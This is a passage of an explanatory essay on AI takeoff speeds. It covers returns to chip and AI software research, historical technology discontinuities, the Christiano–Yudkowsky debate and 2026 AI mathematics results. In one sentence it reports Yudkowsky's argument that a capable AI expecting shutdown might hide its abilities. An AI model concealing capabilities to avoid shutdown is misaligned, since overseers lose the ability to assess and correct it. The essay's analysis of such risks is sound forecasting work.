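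This doesn't contradict Solomonoff. As Sandberg points out, Solomonoff's equations start only when machines reach nearly human intelligence, and before that computers hardly add to the research community. Moravec's equation is easier to test, because in it computers contribute from the beginning. If they had done 10 per cent of the work at the start of 1990, the equation would have reached infinity in 1996. So either computers were doing far less than that, or their contribution didn't grow in proportion to their speed.

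The second explanation is probably a large part of the answer. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster saves an engineer a lot of waiting, but the engineer still has to decide what to simulate and what to change afterwards. If waiting took up a tenth of the job, eliminating it would make the engineer only 11 per cent faster. As with Engelbart's tools, people still did most of the thinking. Chips with more transistors were also harder to design, which offset some of the gain from better software.

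Yudkowsky guessed in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Intel's engineers, if they had to use computers from 1998, would still add transistors faster than Intel had in 1998. If he was right, faster computers explained only part of the industry's progress over the next ten years.

Manufacturing slowed the loop too. A better design helps the next group of designers only after someone has made the chips, which usually takes years and may require new equipment or a new factory. Chan and colleagues contrast this with AI software, which a company can use in research almost as soon as it improves.

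### Eighteen times the effort

Moore's law kept going partly because the industry spent more and more on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this increase in their 2017 working paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up the research and development spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Their measure of research effort is therefore the number of researchers the money could have hired.

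This effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year, while the number of transistors grew at a steady 35 per cent a year. If a constant number of researchers could sustain constant exponential growth, as many economic models assume, 18 times the effort should have made chips improve 18 times as fast. The economists concluded that by 2014 each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. The version they published in 2020 also includes the figure of "more than 18 times", which critics of fast-takeoff models, including Thorstad, cite as evidence of diminishing returns.

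Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in almost every area they studied. Research effort on better corn and soybean seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. The number of clinical trials on heart disease rose about 24-fold between 1968 and 2011, while the years of life saved per trial fell to about a twenty-fifth of the earlier level. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they studied. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

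There were exceptions. Cotton research became slightly more productive if the count includes work on protecting crops from pests and weeds. The productivity of cancer research also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find for a while.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the work, questioned whether the chip result was surprising. It noted that chips had become 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as many transistors as the first, for what it put at 25 times the effort. Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on whether one measures progress in transistors or doublings. Bloom and colleagues count doublings, and acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

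### The returns to chip research

The loop between chips and researchers also runs on doublings, so the same data give an estimate of r, the returns to total research effort. If effort has been rising steadily for a long time, the total to date rises at the same rate as the yearly figure. Then r is simply the growth rate of chip density divided by the growth rate of effort:

$$r = \frac{35}{6.8} \approx 5$$

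The 18-fold rise in effort, a little over four doublings, produced between 21 and 22 doublings of chip density. Bloom and colleagues also tried other definitions of chip research spending, and all of them give an r well above 1.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
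| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the research. Even so, it gives an r of 2.6.

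Solomonoff and Moravec both left out the rising difficulty of research, but including it in Ord's simplified version delays the explosion by only about eight months. By the best-known figure for diminishing returns, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more research than the last. The doublings would then take 2 years, 1.15 years, 8 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the series would reach infinity after about 4.7 years instead of 4.

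Bloom and colleagues had already noted that chips show the weakest diminishing returns of any case they could compare. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly, which used up the easier ideas sooner. They suggest the expansion was worth paying for because so many other industries wanted better chips. So there was a second feedback loop, in which better chips attracted more buyers and the revenue paid for more engineers. This loop depended on hiring people, and it was strong enough to keep progress steady but not to speed it up.

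Chips have an unusually high r, however. For the US economy, where productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent a year and research effort by 4.3 per cent, r is about a third. For corn, where yields grow by about 1.5 per cent a year and research on seeds by 7.8 per cent, r is about 0.2. If programs took over seed research and their number rose only in proportion to yields, progress would slow down.

### Where an r of 5 could mislead

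Correcting some possible errors in the estimate would lower r, but not to near 1. If effort had not been rising steadily before 1971, cumulative effort would have grown faster than yearly effort. For example, if the industry had by 1971 done only five years' worth of research at that year's level, cumulative effort would have risen about 50-fold by 2014, and r would be 3.8.

The engineers also had better computers every year, and the measure of effort counts what firms paid for those computers, not how much they improved. If better tools had made each engineer three times as productive by 2014, the true rise in effort would be 54-fold and r would be about 3.7. For r to fall to 1, each engineer would have to have become more than 100,000 times as productive. Advances in other fields, such as materials science, could have a similar effect. Chip firms benefited from these advances without paying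 for all of the research, and automating chip design wouldn't necessarily speed up progress in those fields.

A more important problem is that the measure of effort includes capital. Research spending pays for laboratory equipment and materials as well as salaries, so dividing it all by a wage counts the equipment as extra researchers. AI could multiply the researchers without multiplying the equipment. Suppose that each accounts for half of effort and that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of equipment, as economists often assume. Doubling the researchers then raises effort by only 41 per cent, and an r of 5 has the effect of an r of 2.5. With the same ability to substitute researchers for equipment, an r of 5 still makes progress accelerate if researchers account for more than about a fifth of effort. But if every experiment needs its own time on a machine, extra researchers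 eventually have to wait for equipment, and a high r doesn't help.

The estimate also leaves out the time and money needed to build factories. In Solomonoff's model, any sum of money buys computing at the current price, however many chips that requires. He guessed that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity in about 11 years. By the same equations, spending $100 billion a year would lead to it in about two months. Even in the slower case, the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks by the time the research community had grown a hundredfold, which is more often than any factory could change its production methods.

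A delay doesn't rule out acceleration. Suppose AI researchers start at the human pace of one doubling every two years but receive new chips only every three years. In the first three years, they design chips that are nearly three times as fast as the ones they run on. Once the new chips arrive, the researchers have time to design about three more doublings before the next delivery, even with an r of 5. But they would have to do this without making any of the chips in between. That seems doubtful, because chipmakers learn a lot about the next generation by manufacturing the current one. Ord shows that a loop with a fixed delay can still grow faster than any exponential, though it can't reach infinity at a finite date.

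The chip record therefore supports critics' argument about manufacturing much better than their argument about diminishing returns. The balance may be different for AI software, because improvements don't have to wait for a factory and Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r are only 1.2 to 1.9.

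## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Progress in chips followed roughly one trend for more than forty years. If nearly all technologies behave like that, a sudden leap in AI would be a rare exception, so the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, looked for such leaps in other technologies. By 2020 it had examined nearly 40 measures of technological progress, including the height of buildings, the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the power of explosives.

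AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, or sudden advance, by how many years the same progress would have taken on the earlier trend. It found ten events that were clear in the data and each equal to more than a century of earlier progress.

One jump came from a new superconductor. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which anyone had seen this happen rose from about 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to about 35 in 1986, or roughly 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93. At the old rate, the extra 58 degrees would have taken about 140 years, the figure AI Impacts gives. But the estimate depends on where the old trend ends. The 1986 record came from a closely related material, and if the two count as a single breakthrough, the starting point becomes the 1973 record of 23 degrees and the estimate rises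 to about 210 years.

Nuclear weapons made a much bigger jump. Weight for weight, gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT, and the best explosives of the Second World War were about 1.6 times as powerful as TNT, so chemists had achieved roughly a threefold gain in a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight. At a threefold gain every thousand years, that jump would have taken about 7,000 years, and AI Impacts reports a similar number. But the first bombs were extremely expensive, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the cost data were poor.

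### Looking for jumps and finding them

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in nearly 40 trends, but this probably overstates how often an ordinary technology has one, because it had asked people to suggest technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend. Many of the trends also cover a century or more, and even a technology certain to jump once in a century has only a one in ten chance of doing so in a given decade.

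Whether a technology jumped ahead of trend also depends on the measure chosen. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is on the list because it was far larger than any ship before it. It failed commercially, and shipbuilders took about four decades to build anything bigger. Anyone who tries enough measures of a technology will eventually find one that jumped, but that measure may not have mattered much.

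None of the ten jumps came from a technology that was improving itself. The study is therefore useful for judging whether a single insight might suddenly make AI much better, but much less so for judging what happens when AI does AI research.

### Four years before one

Paul Christiano, who succeeded Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, argues that weaker versions of a technology usually come before strong ones. If a company can build something impressive today, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. He therefore predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander reports this prediction in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a late-2021 debate between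 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Christiano's prediction is gradual only by the standards of this debate, since doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year. It is compatible even with hyperbolic growth, in which output might double in four years, then two, then one. In the simplest growth model, the prediction fails only when the exponent p is above 3, which makes each doubling take less than a quarter as long as the one before.

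Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how fast AI progress would eventually become than about how much warning people would get. If Christiano is right, governments and researchers will have a few years in which AI is visibly transforming the economy and they can test systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky doubted that smooth progress would look smooth to the people living through it. Suppose that an AI's IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only roughly. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a test. When it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, society changes completely.

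He also thought world output was a poor source of warning. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, and a capable AI that expected people to shut it down might hide what it could do. So far the evidence favours him on this point. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, while the world economy was still growing at about 3 per cent a year. Christiano's prediction hasn't failed, because output has not doubled in a year, but anyone watching output for a warning has seen very little.

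### Apes, aeroplanes and ships

Much of the 2021 debate was about chimpanzees. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first increase made little difference, while the second led to science and nuclear weapons. Developers might likewise get modest results from enlarging their models many times, and then enormous results from enlarging them once more.

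Christiano replied that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will adopt such changes as soon as they find them, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve, but thought it was a poor reason to expect a smooth one. He argued that early humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either. They evolved to make hand axes and outwit one another, and the resulting abilities were general enough for everything else.

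Yudkowsky also cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers, who didn't succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of an earlier failed aeroplane. Christiano also cited the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships. These lists are reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, and the choice of class largely determines the forecast. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the exchange "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky had already concluded in his 2013 report that the available analogies contradict one another, and that people should reason about how self-improvement works instead. Alexander notes that this is in tension with how often Yudkowsky returned to the chimpanzee example.

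The AI Impacts study contains cases for both sides, so it can't settle the matter, but it does allow a rough check of Christiano's explanation that whatever people are trying hard to improve will improve gradually. The *Great Eastern* fits this explanation, since hardly anyone else wanted a ship that big, but the telegraph doesn't. Merchants and governments had wanted faster news for centuries, yet messages still took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship until the first cable cut this to hours in 1858. The cable failed within weeks, but AI Impacts estimates that it was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend. Explosives don't fit either, since armies had wanted stronger ones for just as long. In both cases a new physical mechanism replaced the old one, and demand for the result hadn't brought it about any sooner.

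On self-improvement, Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but not to expect the acceleration to be mild. Christiano accepted that AI that develops better AI would lead to runaway growth.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their theories led to similar predictions for most of the near future. The one question they found was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how progress goes, because he had given it about twice the probability Christiano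 had, though both had thought it unlikely.

### Mathematics in 2026

The same field made a much larger jump the following year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems or by people working closely with them. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

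By AI Impacts' measure, progress in half a year equaled at least 34 years at the earlier average rate, or eight years at the rate of the best earlier year. Both figures fit the description of years of advances compressed into months, although only for one field.

The ranking has an advantage over a company's announcement because it reflects what mathematicians were writing about, not which problems an AI had solved. But mentions measure a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its importance or difficulty. The count also includes a backlog of problems that people had failed to solve, and a solver with different strengths could solve many of them quickly. At the same pace, the list would run out in little more than a year.

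When OpenAI published results on 372 problems in October, it also disclosed how many it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model and fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of the total. Each result took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the model solved a small share of problems across mathematics or nearly all the problems of a particular kind and none of the rest.

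The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, is harder to dismiss as an example chosen after the fact. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model and announced the proof on 20 November. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that people had named this problem as a warning sign for decades, so nobody could say that AI had just solved whichever famous problems turned out to be easy. He added that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

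The record in math gives some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Weaker versions did come first. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, that in 2024 models could barely solve any high-school competition problems, and that the Olympiad gold came a year later. But the number of famous problems solved barely rose until models became better than the best mathematicians at finding proofs, and then it jumped. This pattern is very close to Yudkowsky's story about IQ.

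The jump happened without a closed loop of self-improvement. AI was doing a growing share of the research at the companies involved, but people still directed the work, and proving a theorem doesn't in itself make a model better at building models. According to Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, nobody counts AI's progress over three years from failing at arithmetic to outdoing mathematicians as an intelligence explosion. Very fast gains are therefore possible even if the loop never closes, so seeing one isn't enough to conclude that it has.

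### Is AI research like mathematics?

AI advanced first in mathematics largely because a computer can check the answers. Developers can give a model thousands of problems, reinforce whatever leads to a correct answer, and repeat. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is the same kind of field, and now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Ord has written that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that a system without those abilities still solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also argues that the missing abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change to the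 training recipe produces a better model, and deep learning has needed little new theory so far. They would therefore benefit greatly from a system that could test thousands of plausible ideas.

Patel gives the transformer as an example. Many people had seen what attention, its central mechanism, could do before Google's researchers published the design in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. An AI that had read everything and never got bored might have done so. But the example relies on hindsight, because it leaves out the combinations that looked just as promising in 2015 and failed.

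The way Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof also supports Patel. Alpöge says the proof descends from an older argument about a related problem and began as an attempt to combine two quite different ideas, which is the sort of search Patel describes. Alpöge also says he steered the work to the right setting before Claude went far beyond him. A person with excellent judgement therefore did some of the scoping, and AI research may need such people for a while too.

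Patel may even have conceded too much in saying that AI's progress in mathematics has leaned towards tasks like finding counterexamples, where checking is easiest. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also put them at about a fifth of OpenAI's 372 results. Most of the rest were general proofs. This doesn't answer Ord, because a general proof can still settle a question somebody else thought of.

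The comparison's weak point is that ideas about training are harder to check than proofs. A proof checker gives a definite answer without a laboratory. To test an idea about training, a company has to train a model, and an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it works about ten times as fast and around the clock. But if a fifth of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and the experiments don't get faster, the whole project speeds up less than fivefold.

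Some ideas also take far longer than one experiment to confirm. Patel's introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, describes how Copernicus's model of the planets at first made worse predictions than the theory it replaced, and how confirming a correct idea can take decades. A company that kept only the changes that helped immediately would have rejected Copernicus's model. This is a serious objection to automating the search for a new approach to AI. It matters much less for the steady efficiency gains that most takeoff models are about, because a company can see within weeks or months whether a change has helped.

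Amnon Shashua, who founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye and now runs an AI company, doubts that the leap has spread beyond mathematics. In an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes, *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* ("We are facing superintelligence"), he calls this mathematics' AlphaGo moment but says that AI's work in coding, physics and chemistry is still full of errors. He may well be right about physics and chemistry, but his claim is harder to accept for coding. The same article reports that his company's code generator made one of Nvidia's main software libraries 3.5 times as fast.

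People have been wrong before about what AI's mathematical ability implies for its general ability. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls suggesting to Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, that an AI able to win Olympiad gold could do anything a human can. Sanderson correctly expected the medal to be one more benchmark. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel now says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which holds them back in ordinary jobs. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being unusually well suited to these models and on automated researchers supplying the missing abilities.

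Even if Patel is right about all of this and AI soon matches the best human researchers, it doesn't follow that progress will then feed on itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects very rapid progress but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. We can't test his estimate against the record in mathematics, because solving 32 famous problems didn't greatly increase the number of mathematicians available to work on others.

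## Estimating the returns to AI software research

Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with a forecast by Chan and colleagues that fully automated AI research could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Both concern the same feedback loop, but the forecast depends heavily on how people define and measure r, the returns to research effort.

### Where r comes from

Chan and colleagues apply to software the equation that Charles Jones developed for whole economies:

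$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of quality:

$$g_A = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software quality grow twice as fast. If λ is ½, quality grows only about 1.4 times as fast. If β is 1, a team that has doubled the quality of its software will improve it half as fast with the same effort, because ideas get harder to find.

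In recent years AI software seems to have improved at a fairly steady rate while companies kept adding researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of quality, which gives

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

The estimate of r for chips used the same ratio.

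Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A raised to the power λ − β, so it rises as A grows if r is above 1.

The step from better software to more research is exact only if A measures how efficiently a trained AI uses compute when it runs. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. But most estimates of r are based on training efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to train an AI of a given ability. Higher training efficiency lets a developer train a more capable AI with the same compute, but doesn't let the same chips run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and acknowledge that this is questionable.

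Another problem is that E treats research as a quantity of labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If more researchers can't make up for less talent, making AI more capable adds more to research than the equation allows, and the true r may be higher. E also leaves out data and computing power for experiments, so the true r could be lower.

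### Three subfields and one company

The figures behind the forecast come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They estimated r for three subfields of AI research, using the number of published papers in each as a proxy for effort. (Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of authors, but Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers, partly because more productive researchers publish more.)

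| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The intervals are so wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, not yearly figures. They had to assume that progress had been steady and start from deliberately vague prior assumptions about λ and β.

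The data on chess programs are much better, since ratings show how strong the programs were at each date. Tadepalli lists a published estimate of 0.83 for them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 1.12, which is the lowest central estimate on the list. But chess programs are small and specialised, and may be a poor guide to language models.

Paper counts are a doubtful measure of research effort, because ideas move between subfields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network. These draw heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers misses.

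Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure for language models, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, about its share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, or about 1.3 if only staff are counted. The measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on, and including it would raise r because academia has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if automation multiplied researchers but not the chips they use for experiments, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

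Estimates of software progress vary even more than estimates of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes, r is about 0.5 if software improves 1.5-fold a year, 1.3 if it improves threefold, and 2.7 if it improves tenfold. The lowest figure for software progress covers only the first stage of training, in small models, while the highest covers every kind of software improvement.

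Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and they estimated r at between 1 and 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. It adds that those analyses also overlooked improvements that help mainly in very large training runs, and that accounting for these makes an explosion look less likely.

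Tadepalli estimates how fast the compute required to run a model falls when the score on a test of graduate-level science questions is held fixed. This is closer to the quantity that matters for the loop. The data cover a short period and only a few models, so Tadepalli combines them with three estimates of training efficiency. The resulting estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeds 1 in 56 per cent of simulations.

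### Seventeen months or eight years

For their forecast, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. The next four doublings take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the ninth takes just over two weeks. After nine doublings and about 17 months, the software is 512 times as good. It is also improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If nothing intervened, the equation would reach infinity less than two months later.

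If r is instead 0.73, the bottom of the interval for computer vision, and β stays at 1.01, then λ is also about 0.73 and each doubling takes 21 per cent longer than the last. The first still takes 4.5 months, but the ninth takes about 21 months, and all nine take a little over eight years. At today's pace, they would take less than three and a half years. However, today's pace depends on companies adding researchers every year, while the calculation includes no new researchers except those that better software supplies.

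The table repeats the calculation for other values from Ho and Whitfill's intervals, with the same β and the same first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.21 (top of the interval for language models) | 21% | 6 months |
| 1.89 (central estimate for language models) | 54% | 10 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' average) | 76% | 17 months |
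| 1.07 (bottom of the interval for language models) | 95% | 2 years 10 months |
| 0.73 (bottom of the interval for computer vision) | 121% | 8 years |
| 0.38 (bottom of the interval for reinforcement learning) | 154% | 34 years |

Most of the range lies above 1, so this evidence somewhat favours acceleration. But the estimates for the three subfields use the same method and share any flaws in it, so they are not independent tests.

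### An exponent above 1

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's version of the equation excludes values above 1, and Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates with an exponent above 1 unrealistic.

Taken literally, the exponent implies absurdly fast progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. If research effort jumped a thousandfold, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and the next doubling would take 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. Even with a λ of 1, it would take only about three hours. The 17-month forecast avoids this only because it assumes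 that the automated workforce starts at today's pace. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, but the equation has no minimum time for an experiment.

Ho and Whitfill explain that the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately. If quality and effort have both grown at constant rates, a λ of 0.70 and a β of about 0.5 fit the data as well as a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They hope their estimate of the ratio between the two is still reasonably accurate.

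Even if it is, the 17 months may not be, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. If λ is ½, this takes about 44 months, and by then the software has to be about 17 million times as good as at the start. The forecast would therefore hold only if r stayed above 1 over a far larger range of improvement.

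Research effort may instead have grown faster than the number of papers, in which case the method overstates λ, and r along with it. If the true λ is 1 and β is 1.01, r is 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. To find out which correction is right, researchers would need a period in which effort changed sharply, or an experiment that changed it on purpose, because more years of steady growth in papers and software quality wouldn't settle the question.

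### Rising costs and a weak loop

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises their argument that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

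This conflicts less with Chan and colleagues than it seems to. Their β of 1.01 also implies that ideas get harder to find, as any β above 0 does. Even with their r of 1.39, each doubling of quality takes about 65 per cent more research than the one before. As with chips, needing more research for each doubling doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

Spending also differs from the number of researchers as a measure of effort because it includes compute. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If each step of progress is getting more expensive, part of the reason may be that labs have chosen to run larger experiments.

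If the loop has to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam argues, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is enough. The lowest value in any of Ho and Whitfill's intervals is 0.38, so uncertainty about r is unlikely to explain the difference. The fact that people still do part of the work doesn't fully explain it either, because Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would run away.

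The main difference seems to be in what they assume better software adds to research. Naam argues, in Smith's summary, that each gain in AI capability should speed up automated research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. The calculation with r assumes that doubling software quality doubles research and that nothing else runs short. For an r of 1.39 to fall to Naam's range, doubling software quality would have to add only about 5 to 10 per cent to research.

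That could easily be true while AI needs frequent help, and Naam points to OpenAI's records of how seldom its models finish longer research tasks alone. It is harder to believe under full automation, because halving the cost of running an AI researcher would then pay for twice as many. Naam would have to show that the extra researchers contribute almost nothing. He has begun to argue something like this in a later post, which Smith describes as arguing that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Naam also acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

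### A threshold for today's loop

Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. To do this, they need to know how much a more capable AI adds to research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

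On past trends, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so r is 1 and the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points makes research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive for each point.

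They then compared this with the productivity gains from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

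Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

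The threshold also depends on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent. A gain of 9 per cent per point would already exceed that, but a gain of 4 per cent would not. Whether the loop has passed the threshold therefore depends on r, which is uncertain, and on how accurately engineers judge their own productivity.

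Two of the economists, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop was still below the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. This is consistent with their forecast, which begins only when AI does all the research.

Better data on software efficiency would narrow the disagreement most. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion also requires AI to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for knowing the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85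 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues note that since 2024 outsiders have had only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train leading models, and ask AI companies to publish the real figures.

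## How the choice of equation changes the forecast

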